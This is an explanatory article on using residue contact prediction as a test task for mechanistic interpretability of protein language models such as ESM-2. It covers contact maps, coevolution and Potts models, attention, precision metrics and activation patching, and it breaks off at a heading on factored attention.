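# Contact prediction as a test task for interpreting protein language models

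## Residue contacts, protein language models and how a predicted contact map is scored

Contact prediction is the task of predicting, from a protein's sequence alone, which parts of the chain are close together once it has folded. Protein language models, neural networks that learn by filling in missing amino acids, do this well, although their training includes no protein structures. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use the task to test their methods. Understanding their work requires some knowledge of biology and transformers, and care in interpreting scores.

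### Chains, folds and contact maps

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty common kinds. Biologists call each amino acid in the chain a residue and number the residues from one end to the other; L is the number of residues. Each kind has a one-letter code, so a sequence can be written as a string. For example, the green fluorescent protein of a jellyfish starts with MSKGEELFTG. All residues share the same backbone and differ in the side chain that sticks out from it. The backbone contains a carbon atom called Cα, and the first atom of the side chain is a carbon called Cβ. Glycine, the smallest amino acid, has no Cβ.

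Most protein chains fold into a compact shape, and the overall path a chain takes through space is called its fold. Two local patterns, helices and strands, recur in nearly all folds. In a helix, the chain coils, making a full turn every three or four residues. A strand is an almost straight stretch of the chain, and strands line up side by side to form sheets.

A contact is a pair of residues closer than a set distance in the folded structure, commonly 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). For a protein of L residues, a contact map is an L by L table with a mark wherever the row's residue and the column's residue are in contact. Rotating the protein changes its coordinates but not its contact map.

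A protein of 60 residues might have a helix at positions 3 to 14 and two strands, at 20 to 26 and 50 to 56, that lie side by side and run in opposite directions. In the helix, each residue touches the ones three and four places further on, so 3 touches 6 and 7, and 4 touches 7 and 8. These contacts form a thin band beside the main diagonal of the contact map. In the strands, residue 20 sits across from 56, 21 from 55, and so on down to 26 across from 50. These pairs form a short line of seven marks, well away from the diagonal and at right angles to it. If the second strand ran the same way as the first, 20 would face 50, 21 would face 51, and the line would be parallel to the diagonal.

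The band indicates a helix, which a great many proteins have. The seven marks are more informative because they bring together two stretches of chain that are 24 to 36 positions apart, which rules out most ways of arranging the chain in space. The field calls a contact long-range when its residues are at least 24 positions apart. Yuan, Chen and Kihara (2012), in *Effective inter-residue contact definitions for accurate protein fold recognition*, measured how well contacts at different separations identify proteins with the same fold. They ranked pairs of proteins by the fraction of contacts the two had in common. Their score was the chance that a same-fold pair ranks above a different-fold pair, so guessing would score 0.5. The score was 0.707 for contacts 5 to 10 positions apart, 0.754 for those 11 to 23 apart, and 0.875 for those more than 23 apart.

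In principle, a full contact map holds enough information to rebuild a protein's three-dimensional structure. Yuan and colleagues cite a method that can do this from a sparse map, with only about one contact for every eight residues. A predictor that gets a modest number of long-range contacts right has therefore captured much of the fold.

### Why touching residues change together

Proteins that descend from a common ancestor usually keep the same fold while their sequences diverge. A multiple sequence alignment (MSA) lists these sequences one per row, with gaps inserted so that corresponding positions share a column.

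Suppose that positions 21 and 55 of the 60-residue protein touch. Position 21 holds lysine, which is positively charged, and position 55 holds glutamate, which is negatively charged, so the two attract. A mutation that puts glutamate at 21 makes the residues repel each other and weakens the structure, until a second mutation puts lysine at 55 and restores the attraction. Columns 21 and 55 of the alignment therefore vary together across many species, usually with lysine in one and glutamate in the other, and this correlated change is called coevolution.

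In *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation*, Marks, Colwell and colleagues (2011) used inferred contacts to compute the structures of fifteen proteins of 48 to 258 residues, with no known structure as a template. Their models came within 2.7 to 4.8 ångströms of the real structure over at least two-thirds of each chain. Simple correlation between alignment columns had not been good enough, because if residue B touches both A and C, then A and C tend to vary together even when they are far apart. Marks and colleagues therefore used a Potts model, a statistical model of the whole protein family that separates direct couplings from indirect ones. They also list other sources of misleading correlation: alignments with too few sequences, uneven sampling of the family tree, and residues that coevolve because they both bind some other molecule.

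Researchers also disagree about whether paired mutations explain these correlations. Talavera, Lovell and Whelan (2015), in *Covariation Is a Poor Measure of Molecular Coevolution*, found that covarying substitutions mostly occur on different branches of the evolutionary tree, where they look like independent events, and calculated that coordinated substitutions would take unfeasibly long to arise. *The Structural Determinants of Intra-Protein Compensatory Substitutions* (2022), however, reports that coevolving residues are more often in contact than other residues with the same rate of evolution and exposure to solvent. The dispute matters less for contact prediction, because both sides accept that correlated columns are useful for finding structure, and a model trained on sequences can learn only from the correlations, whatever produced them. "Coevolution" below means the correlation and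 implies nothing about the order of the mutations.

### Learning by filling in blanks

A protein language model learns from sequences much as a text model learns from sentences. Most of the models in this field use masked language modelling, in which the model predicts letters that have been hidden from a sequence. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian*, a web page on a recent model, illustrates this with the fluorescent protein from above, whose sequence begins MSK_EEL_TG once some letters are hidden. The model must predict the missing G and F.

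During training, a program hides a random 15 per cent of the positions in each sequence. (This is the figure for ESM-2, the family of models that most of the interpretability work concerns.) For every hidden position the network outputs a probability for each amino acid, and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters so as to reduce the loss

loss = −Σ log p(xᵢ | the unmasked residues), summed over the hidden positions i,

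where xᵢ is the amino acid that really stands at position i. A network that gives the right answer a probability of one half pays 0.69 for that position. One that spreads its bets evenly over twenty amino acids pays 3.0.

Researchers usually quote the result as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of amino acids that remain plausible at a position according to the model. It ranges from 1 for a perfect model to 20 for one that guesses at random. *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model* (Lin, Akin and colleagues, 2023) reports 10.45 for the smallest ESM-2 model and 6.37 for the largest, on sequences held out of training.

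Contacts would help with this exercise. If position 55 of the example protein is hidden, glutamate becomes a better guess when position 21 holds lysine, and lysine becomes a better guess when position 21 holds glutamate. A network that learns this dependence lowers its loss. But the training data doesn't label which pairs of positions matter, and it includes no alignment whose columns could be compared. ESM-2 was trained on about 65 million different sequences, mixed across all protein families and each presented on its own. As Lin and colleagues point out, anything such a model contains about structure must come from patterns in the sequences.

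### Inside an attention head

The ESM models are transformers, networks that process a sequence through a stack of layers. Each residue starts out as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them, and interpretability researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. If the model's prediction for position 55 depends on the residue at position 21, an attention head, or several in sequence, must have moved that information.

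A single attention head works like this:

1. It multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices. This gives three shorter vectors per position: a query, a key and a value.
2. For every pair of positions i and j, it takes the dot product of the query at i and the key at j and divides by √n, where n is the length of those vectors. The result is a single score, high when query and key point in similar directions.
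3. It turns the scores in each row into weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.
4. For each position i it adds up the values from all positions j, each multiplied by its weight. After one more matrix multiplication the sum joins the residual stream at i.

Except for the last multiplication, steps 2 to 4 are softmax(QKᵀ/√n)·V in matrix form. The weights from step 3 form the attention map, an L by L table in which row i holds the weights that position i gives to every other position, before or after it in the chain.

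An attention map has the same shape as a contact map, and this resemblance first led researchers to look for contacts in attention maps. But a contact map is symmetric, whereas in an attention map position 21 can give a large weight to position 55 while 55 gives almost none to 21. Each row of an attention map must also sum to 1, even for a residue with no distant contacts. ESM-1b, an earlier model from the same line, has 33 layers of 20 heads, so a protein of 200 residues produces 660 maps with 40,000 weights each.

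After the last layer, an output step converts the vector at each position into a score for every amino acid, and a softmax turns these scores into the probabilities used to compute the loss. The model does not output a contact map, so researchers have to extract one, most often with a small contact regression that combines the attention maps.

### The ESM models

ESM stands for Evolutionary Scale Modeling, a line of models that began at Facebook AI Research, now part of Meta. *Biological structure and function emerge from scaling unsupervised learning* (Rives, Meier and colleagues, 2021) reported that models trained only on sequences contain information about secondary structure (the helices and strands) and contacts. The same project released ESM-1b, which has 650 million parameters, in December 2020. ESM-2 followed in August 2022 in six sizes. The figures in the table come from *Evolutionary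 Scale Modeling*, Facebook AI Research's documentation of the released code. The last column gives the share of true contacts among the L highest-scoring long-range pairs, averaged over a large set of test proteins.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Vector length | Long-range precision at L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-1b | 650 million | 33 | 1,280 | 0.411 |
| ESM-2 | 8 million | 6 | 320 | 0.159 |
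| ESM-2 | 35 million | 12 | 480 | 0.288 |
| ESM-2 | 150 million | 30 | 640 | 0.422 |
| ESM-2 | 650 million | 33 | 1,280 | 0.501 |
| ESM-2 | 3 billion | 36 | 2,560 | 0.527 |
| ESM-2 | 15 billion | 48 | 5,120 | 0.545 |

Increasing model size from 8 million to 650 million parameters triples the precision, but the next twentyfold increase adds only about four points. This is convenient for interpretability, since the 650-million-parameter model achieves most of the largest model's precision and is much easier to analyze.

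The average hides how differently model size affects individual proteins. Lin and colleagues found that precision reaches its best at fairly small model sizes for proteins with many relatives in the training set, but keeps improving as models grow for proteins with few. How well a model predicts a protein's contacts therefore depends partly on how much of that protein's family was in the training data.

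ESMC (ESM Cambrian) is the successor to ESM-2. The first versions date from 2024, and Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation, released the family openly in May 2026. The models have 300 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters, with 30, 36 and 80 layers respectively. They are trained on the same kind of masked prediction task as ESM-2, but with far more sequences, about 2.8 billion. In Biohub's comparison, the 600-million-parameter ESMC performs about as well as the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2. Nearly all the interpretability work on contacts still concerns ESM-2.

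ESMFold, released in November 2022, predicts full three-dimensional protein structures by feeding ESM-2's internal vectors into a folding module, which outputs the coordinates of the atoms. The folding module learned from experimentally determined structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, so ESMFold's predictions depend on both what ESM-2 learned from sequences and what the folding module learned from structures. People sometimes attribute these predictions to ESM-2 alone. Studying what a network learns from masked language modelling alone requires examining ESM-2 without the folding module.

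### Scoring a predicted contact map

Every contact predictor gives each pair of residues a score. To evaluate a predictor, researchers rank the pairs from highest to lowest score, keep the top of the list and calculate precision, the fraction of those pairs that are contacts in the known structure. Longer proteins have more contacts, so the number of pairs kept is proportional to L, the protein's length in residues. Precision at L, L/2 and L/5 (P@L, P@L/2 and P@L/5) is calculated on the top L, L/2 and L/5 pairs.

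Researchers also sort the pairs by their separation along the chain. Short-range pairs are 6 to 11 positions apart, medium-range pairs 12 to 23, and long-range pairs 24 or more. Researchers usually leave out pairs fewer than 6 positions apart because those mostly belong to the same helix or strand, according to *RRCRank*, a paper on one prediction method.

A protein of 200 residues has 15,576 long-range pairs. Long-range P@L/2 is the fraction of the 100 highest-scoring pairs that are true contacts, so if 67 are, P@L/2 is 0.67. If the protein has 300 long-range contacts, picking pairs at random would score about 0.02, so 0.67 is far above chance. The predictor has still missed 233 of the 300 contacts, which precision doesn't measure. In a protein of the same length with only 80 long-range contacts, even a perfect predictor could not score above 0.80.

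Precision depends heavily on the length of the list. *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners* (Rao, Meier and colleagues, 2020) reports that ESM-1b's long-range precision on 14,842 test proteins is 0.411 at L, 0.533 at L/2 and 0.661 at L/5. The predictions are the same in each case, but precision rises as the list shrinks to the pairs that the model ranks highest. Precision also depends on the range of the contacts. The same model's short-range precision at L is only 0.216, probably in large part because many proteins have far fewer than L contacts at that range, so a list of L pairs must contain misses.

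Definitions of a contact vary. Rao and colleagues use the one from CASP, a regular blind test of structure prediction, which counts two residues as in contact if their Cβ atoms are less than 8 ångströms apart, with Cα used for glycine. Others measure between Cα atoms, with a cutoff of 8 or 10 ångströms. No definition is clearly best. Yuan and colleagues compared 45 and found that 7 ångströms between Cβ atoms worked best for recognising folds, but the best Cα definition scored almost the same (0.908 against 0.909), and the best choice differed from fold to fold.

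Small differences in definition can still change a score. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, re-ran a method that extracts contacts from ESM-2 by substituting amino acids. Zhang and colleagues, who invented the method, had reported a precision of 0.80 with the 650-million-parameter model, using the top L pairs and a cutoff of 10 ångströms between Cα atoms. On 200 proteins from the same benchmark, Thorstenson got 0.733, using the top L/2 long-range pairs and a cutoff of 8 ångströms between Cβ atoms. Scoring fewer pairs would normally raise precision, so the stricter contact definition and the restriction to long-range pairs presumably lowered it. The smaller sample may also have shifted it slightly. Biohub scores ESMC on all pairs 6 or more positions apart. Precision figures from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, and it is much safer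 to compare methods under one fixed definition.

Some of the errors are also less wrong than the score suggests. Rao and colleagues found that most of ESM-1b's false positives lay within a few positions of a true contact on the map, and that some might have counted as correct under another definition of a contact. In one case the prediction was far from any true contact, but the protein works as a pair of identical chains, and the predicted residues touch between the two copies.

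High precision shows that a model contains extractable contact information. A mechanistic analysis looks for the internal parts and steps that cause the model's output, so finding a part whose activity correlates with the output is not enough. In their review *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design*, Hunklinger and Ferruz (2025) point out that even when attention captures the relevant interactions between residues, the model does not necessarily use them to produce its output.

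## Why contact prediction was chosen as the behaviour to explain

To find out which parts of a network produce a prediction, researchers change its internal activations while it runs and measure the effect on the output. They are usually looking for a circuit, a small set of internal components that can produce a behaviour largely without the rest of the network. The search works only if the model performs the behaviour well, a single number can measure it, and there are two nearly identical inputs, one that produces the behaviour and one that doesn't. These requirements come from work on text models.

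### A sentence with two names

The standard example is indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI text model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, does this. Wang and colleagues chose the task because it is linguistically meaningful and has a simple solution: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which studies the same task, adds two practical reasons. The answer is a single token (the unit of text that the model predicts), which makes scoring easy, and a researcher can vary the names, places and objects in a controlled way.

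GPT-2 small does this well. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, it rated the right name as more likely than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues measured the gap as a logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", where a logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before the softmax. The average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

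For the altered twin, change the second "John" to "Mary": "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John". The two sentences have the same length and grammar, so any difference between the network's activations on them comes from which name is repeated. Activation patching uses such a pair in three runs:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and store its activations.
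2. Run it on the twin and record the output.
3. Run it on the twin again, but set one component, such as a single attention head, to its stored value from the original sentence.

If the third run moves the answer back towards "Mary", that component matters for the task. The size of the effect is

effect = (LD patched − LD twin) / (LD original − LD twin),

where LD is the logit difference. An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original preference. With a more selective form of patching, Wang and colleagues identified 26 of the model's 144 heads as the circuit for this task.

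The result depends on how the researcher sets up the comparison. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares the common choices and recommends making the twin by swapping words. The main alternative adds random noise to the vectors that represent a word, and Zhang and Nanda suspect that this breaks the mechanism as well as removing the information. On ordinary sentences, the heads that copy the answer give 0.58 of their attention to the right name, but with noise they split it almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21.

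Zhang and Nanda also prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer. Two attention heads in GPT-2 small make the right name less likely. In the twin prompt, the right name's probability is only 0.03, so patching in one of these heads can lower it by at most 0.03, and the probability measure missed one of the two. The logit difference is also unaffected by components that raise the logits of all names equally.

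The results also depend on which word is altered. Changing the second "John" did not reveal most of the heads that copy the answer, but changing the other two names did. A single pair of inputs therefore exposes only the part of the mechanism that handles the difference between the two inputs.

### How contact prediction compares

ESM-2 is good at predicting contacts. *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) tested its 3-billion-parameter version on 1,431 proteins. Long-range P@L/2 was 0.87 with the contact regression, against 0.67 for a linear model of coevolution fitted to each protein's alignment. ESM-2 is not trained to predict contacts, so explaining how it does so would also help explain what a network learns about structure from filling in amino acids.

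Predicted contacts can be checked against laboratory results such as crystal structures, so nobody has to judge by eye whether the model's output makes sense. These results can't confirm a proposed circuit, however. Hunklinger and Ferruz point out that no ground truth exists for how a model reaches its decisions.

Contacts also suit the architecture. A contact is a pair of positions, and attention works on pairs of positions too, as Rao and colleagues point out, so a researcher can start with a concrete guess about where in the network to look. Most other properties of a protein, such as what it binds or which family it belongs to, offer no such starting point.

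Another advantage is that researchers completely understand how the Potts model solves the same problem. They can alter the input in a way that provably doesn't change a Potts model's contacts, and check whether a language model's contacts change. *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* (Batra and Keluskar, 2026) did this by renaming the amino acids. Every lysine in a protein family might become a tryptophan, every tryptophan a serine, and so on through all twenty. The columns of the alignment remain exactly as correlated as before, so a Potts model fitted to the renamed family finds the same contacts. Across nine proteins, ESM-2 with 650 million parameters kept on average only 1.5 per cent of its own top L/2 long-range contacts. It kept 65.5 per cent when the renaming only exchanged chemically similar amino acids.

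Batra and Keluskar conclude that accurate contacts don't prove that a model computes them from coevolution. They are right that ESM-2 depends on the actual letters, but the comparison is uneven because the Potts model is refitted to the renamed family, while ESM-2 keeps the weights it learned from real sequences. If those weights store the fact that lysine at one position goes with glutamate at another, renaming both would make that fact useless, even though it came from coevolution. MSA Transformer, a related model, takes a whole alignment as input and so receives the renamed family. It kept only 14.7 per cent, but its weights also come from training on the real letters.

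The last requirement is a pair of nearly identical inputs, and masking provides one. Zhang and colleagues masked most of a protein, leaving visible only two short segments that touch in the fold and some of the residues flanking them. In many cases, unmasking one more residue on each side made the model predict the missing contacts almost at once. Nainani, Reimer and colleagues used this effect in the first circuit analysis of a protein language model, *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction* (2025). One of the two proteins they studied is MetXA, a bacterial enzyme. Unmasking two more of its residues raises contact recovery (the share of the full-sequence contact signal that survives masking) from 0.02 to 0.58.

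Like the Mary and John pair, the two inputs here differ only slightly, at two positions. Unlike that pair, neither is an ordinary input for the model. With 44 flanking residues visible beside each 11-residue segment, about 70 per cent of MetXA is masked, compared with 15 per cent in training. The masking is nearly the same in both inputs, so it can't easily explain the difference in the model's output, but the model may work differently on a complete protein. Both inputs also show the two touching segments in full, so patching will tend to find components that respond to the extra flanking residues and miss any that process the segments in the same way in both runs.

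### The readout and the single score

GPT-2 outputs "Mary" directly, but ESM-2 outputs amino acids, so Nainani and colleagues add the contact regression, which predicts contacts from ESM-2's attention maps. A component can therefore be included in the circuit because it changes those maps, whether or not they affect the amino acids that ESM-2 predicts. The regression probably contributes little knowledge of proteins. When Rao and colleagues fitted one for ESM-1b to a single protein, its long-range precision at L was 0.392, compared with 0.411 when they used twenty proteins. So the contact information is already in the attention maps, but this result doesn't show what else the network does with it.

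Patching also needs a single number, and a contact map has thousands of entries. Nainani and colleagues look only at the pairs with one residue in each segment, 121 pairs for two segments of 11, and calculate

m(X) = Σ P(contact | X) / Σ P(contact | full sequence),

where X is the partly masked sequence and both sums run over those pairs. The denominator is the model's own prediction for the unmasked protein, so the experimental structure plays no part in the score. If ESM-2 wrongly predicted a contact from the full sequence and predicted it again from the masked one, m would be high.

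The sum also ignores where the contacts are. Suppose the full sequence gives two pairs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the masked sequence gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are equal, so m is 1, which indicates perfect recovery even though the masked sequence produces the wrong contact map. Zhang and colleagues had used a different formula, which multiplies the two probabilities for each pair, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the squared full-sequence probabilities. Here, that formula gives 0.18/0.82, or 0.22. Nainani and colleagues plan to examine the effect on each contact separately in future work.

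Nainani and colleagues also build their score from probabilities, which Zhang and Nanda advise against. The problem with heads that push against the answer is smaller here, because the patching goes in the other direction, from the failing run into the successful one. The score starts at 0.58 for MetXA, so it can rise or fall. But the score subtracts nothing comparable to the logit for "John" in the logit difference, so a component that raised the probability of contact for every pair in the protein would look specific to these two segments.

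### Other behaviours that researchers have tried to explain

Contact prediction is one of several targets in work on protein models. The table compares what each requires.

| Behaviour | Source of the right answer | Added readout | Possible altered twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact prediction | Experimental structures | Usually the contact regression | The same protein with a few more residues masked |
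| Filling in a masked amino acid | The sequence itself | None | The same sequence with substitutions elsewhere |
| Family classification | Database labels | A trained classifier for each family | No obvious one |
| Effects of mutations | Laboratory measurements | None, or a trained predictor | The unmutated protein |
| Matching features to annotations | Database annotations | None, since no output is scored | None |

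Filling in a masked amino acid is the closest equivalent to the GPT-2 task, since it is what the model was trained to do. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) used proteins in which a segment occurs twice and masked one residue in one of the copies. ESM-3 and ESMC filled it in correctly at least 99 per cent of the time when the copies were identical, and about 79 per cent of the time when they had diverged. To make the altered version of each protein, the researchers replaced every residue in the other copy with its most similar substitute, so the answer could no longer be copied. They found attention heads that look up the matching position in the other copy, much as heads in text models do with repeated phrases. The result is clean, but it explains copying, which doesn't require any information about the fold.

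A model may predict a masked residue correctly without using the other residues. Cells start building proteins with methionine, and most sequences in the databases begin with it. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, masked the first residue of 500 proteins that begin with something else, and the 8-million-parameter ESM-2 still predicted methionine for most of them. They traced the prediction to a head in the last layer that reads from the marker placed before the sequence, so the model was using a default for that position. Most other positions have no clear-cut answer to study, since even the largest ESM-2 typically leaves about six amino acids plausible.

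Family classification means deciding whether a protein belongs to a given family. Databases supply many labels, and the answer is yes or no. In *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for each family on the output of the last feed-forward network in the 8-million-parameter ESM-2. The average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of family members found and has a maximum of 1, was 0.92. They then replaced the model's feed-forward networks with sparser substitutes and searched these for circuits. The circuits reached an F1 score of 0.73 with about 150 units on average. Throughout, they held the output of the attention heads fixed at its original values, so their circuits leave out how information moves between residues, which is what a study of contacts most needs to explain. A classifier may also succeed by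 recognising one short motif typical of the family, without any information about how the chain folds.

The models are not very good at predicting the effects of mutations, although the task offers ready-made pairs of a wild type (the natural protein) and its mutant, and laboratories have measured the effects of thousands of mutations. Tsui and colleagues trained predictors on ESM-2's last layer for 12 sets of measurements and obtained an average rank correlation of 0.50, where 1 would mean that the predicted and measured orders agree completely. Batra and Keluskar found that ESM-2 had a usable signal on only 11 of the 15 sets they tried. Hunklinger and Ferruz describe work by Gordon and colleagues in which performance also suffered when the probability the model assigned to the wild type was too high or too low. Even an accurate prediction would be hard to trace to structure, because a mutation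 can destabilise the fold, block a binding site or do damage in some other way, and one measured value can combine all of these effects.

The last approach starts with the model's internal activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites them as a few active units, called latents, out of thousands, and researchers check which latents are active on residues that a database marks as, say, a binding site. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that SAE latents match biological concepts far better than single neurons do. The method scales to thousands of latents and can suggest what each one represents. But it can find only concepts already in the database, and a latent may match an annotation perfectly without influencing any prediction.

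### The reasons Nainani and colleagues give

SAEs had shown which concepts protein models encode, but not which of these a model depends on. Nainani and colleagues wanted to find out, which requires intervening on the latents and measuring an output. They argue that the ideal task for this is one where a small change in the input switches the behaviour almost completely, because fewer other differences can then confound the result. They chose contact prediction because Zhang and colleagues had already documented such a switch there. They base their stated case on this switch rather than on the experimental structures or the resemblance between contacts and attention.

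Zhang and colleagues had shown the switch in the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, but public SAEs existed only for the 650-million-parameter model. Nainani and colleagues therefore searched the same set of proteins and picked two, MetXA and TOP2, that also switched in the smaller model. In TOP2, a yeast enzyme, contact recovery rises from 0.06 to 0.86 when four more residues are unmasked. Choosing proteins that switch abruptly provides a large effect to study with patching. However, the circuit they found comes from only these two proteins, and proteins whose contacts return gradually may depend on different components.

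## How attention can represent couplings between residues

Before protein language models, researchers usually predicted contacts without any known structures by fitting a Potts model to the alignment of each protein family. With two simplifications, a single attention layer becomes a Potts model, usually with far fewer parameters. This gives an exact account of one way attention could store the couplings between residues.

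### The Potts model of one family

A Potts model assigns a probability to every possible sequence, using two kinds of parameter. A field hᵢ(a) is the preference of position i for amino acid a. A coupling Jᵢⱼ(a, b) is the preference for having a at position i and b at position j together. The probability of a sequence x is

P(x) = (1/Z) exp( Σᵢ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) ),

where Z is the total of the exponentials over all possible sequences, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists call the sum inside the exponential, with its sign reversed, the energy, so probable sequences have low energy. In the 60-residue protein from earlier, in which positions 21 and 55 attract each other, the coupling for lysine at 21 and glutamate at 55 would be positive, and the coupling for two lysines would be negative.

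*Improved contact prediction in proteins* (Ekeberg, Lövkvist and colleagues, 2012) explains that this is the simplest model that can reproduce both how often each amino acid occurs in each column of the alignment and how often each pair of amino acids occurs in each pair of columns. The alignment's gap symbol counts as a 21st letter, so even this model has 21 × 21 = 441 couplings for every pair of positions, or about 780,000 for a family of length 60.

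The fit also has to allow for uneven sampling of the family tree. The common remedy is to divide each sequence's weight by the number of sequences nearly identical to it, typically those that differ at fewer than 20 to 30 per cent of positions. Cocco, Feinauer and colleagues (2017) describe this remedy in *Inverse Statistical Physics of Protein Sequences*, but they regard properly removing the bias as an open problem.

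### Correlation without coupling

Direct coupling analysis is the practice of fitting a Potts model and predicting contacts from its couplings instead of from the correlations between columns. A small example shows why the difference matters. Let three positions A, B and C each have two states, +1 and −1, in place of 21 letters. A is coupled to B and B to C, both with strength 1, and A and C are not coupled:

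P(A, B, C) ∝ exp(AB + BC).

For a given B, the state of A that matches B has weight e and the other has weight 1/e, so A matches B with probability e/(e + 1/e) = 0.88. The correlation is the probability of matching minus the probability of differing, here 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76, which is tanh(1). C matches B with the same probability. A and C match when both match B or both differ from it. This has probability 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.79, so their correlation is 0.79 − 0.21 = 0.58.

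| Pair | Coupling | Correlation | Entry in the inverse correlation matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 0.76 | −1.81 |
| B–C | 1 | 0.76 | −1.81 |
| A–C | 0 | 0.58 | 0 |

Two positions elsewhere in the protein with a direct coupling of 0.5 would have a correlation of tanh(0.5) = 0.46. A ranking by correlation would put A–C above this pair, although A and C have no coupling.

Inverting the correlation matrix removes the indirect effect, as the zero in the last column shows. Mean-field, the fastest version of direct coupling analysis, estimates the couplings as the negative of this inverse. In the example it finds the right pairs but overestimates their strength, at 1.81 instead of 1. The zero is exact because the chain has no loops. Contacts in a real protein form many loops, so the inverse gives only an approximation.

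The mean-field approximation made direct coupling analysis practical. According to Ekeberg and colleagues, it ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than the first implementation. *Direct-coupling analysis of residue co-evolution captures native contacts across many protein families* (2011) reports that the mean-field version recovered the overall structure of the contact map for most of the protein domains examined. A strong coupling is good evidence of a contact but not proof, because some strong couplings have other causes, including alternative shapes of the same protein.

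### Fitting by prediction

The obvious way to fit a Potts model is to choose the parameters that make the alignment most probable. This requires Z, which for 60 positions is a sum of about 10⁷⁹ terms. Pseudolikelihood avoids the sum by asking how well the model predicts each position from all the others:

p(xᵢ = a | the rest) = exp( hᵢ(a) + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ(a, xⱼ) ) / Σ꜀ exp( hᵢ(c) + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ(c, xⱼ) ).

Z cancels, and the denominator has only 21 terms, one for each letter c. In the three-position example, A matches B 88 per cent of the time whatever the state of C. With enough data, the best prediction of A therefore has a coupling of exactly 1 to B and 0 to C. Ekeberg and colleagues found that pseudolikelihood predicted contacts in real protein families considerably better than the mean-field method. *Benchmarking inverse statistical approaches for protein structure and design* (2016) reports the same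 ranking of the two methods on four model proteins simple enough to solve exactly. On those proteins too, Potts couplings generally did better than a direct measure of correlation.

Predicting a residue from the rest of the sequence is also how protein language models learn. Rao and colleagues set the two objectives side by side. Written as losses for one sequence, they are

pseudolikelihood loss = −Σ log p(xᵢ | all other residues), summed over every position i,

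masked-language-model loss = −Σ log p(xᵢ | the residues outside M), summed over the positions i in M,

where M is a randomly chosen set of masked positions. If M contains one position at a time, the second loss becomes the first, apart from a constant factor. Rao and colleagues therefore treat masked language modelling as a generalisation of pseudolikelihood.

When masked language modelling hides several positions together, a network can predict them better by learning indirect correlations as well as direct couplings. For example, if M contains both A and B, C is the only remaining clue to A. C is useful because it matches A 79 per cent of the time, but a model that relied only on direct couplings would ignore it and guess.

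### From couplings to a contact map

A fitted Potts model has a 21 by 21 table of couplings for each pair of positions, whereas a contact map needs one number. The standard choice is the Frobenius norm, which measures the overall size of the table:

Fᵢⱼ = √( Σₐ,ᵦ Jᵢⱼ(a, b)² ), summed over all pairs of letters a and b.

Because the norm squares each entry, strong preferences and strong aversions both count as coupling. But the norm is meaningful only after the table has been centred. Adding 5 to every entry of a table multiplies the weight of every sequence by the same factor, which Z cancels, so no probability changes. Yet if the table's 441 entries were all zero, this would raise its norm from 0 to 105. Researchers therefore first shift each table so that every row and column sums to zero, which moves any preference that concerns only one position into the fields. This version of the model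 has the smallest norms of all the equivalent ones.

Some positions still score highly with almost every other position, because their column is very variable or because of the family's shared ancestry. The average product correction (APC) subtracts the score that a pair would be expected to have from its row and column alone:

Fᵢⱼ(corrected) = Fᵢⱼ − Fᵢ Fⱼ / F,

where Fᵢ is the sum of row i, Fⱼ the sum of column j, and F the sum of the whole table. The following table has scores for three positions. Its diagonal is filled in, as it is in an attention map, to which researchers apply the same correction.

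| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Position 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Position 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 |

The total is 40. Before correction, the pair 2–3 ranks first with a score of 6. The corrected scores are:

- 1–2: 4 − (8 × 14)/40 = 1.2
- 1–3: 3 − (8 × 18)/40 = −0.6
- 2–3: 6 − (14 × 18)/40 = −0.3

Position 3 has high scores throughout, so its score of 6 with position 2 is slightly lower than expected. After the correction, the pair 1–2 ranks first. *Interpreting Potts and Transformer Protein Models Through the Lens of Simplified Attention* (Bhattacharya, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) found that the correction raised the median precision of Potts models by 0.1, which is a substantial improvement.

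### Factored attention

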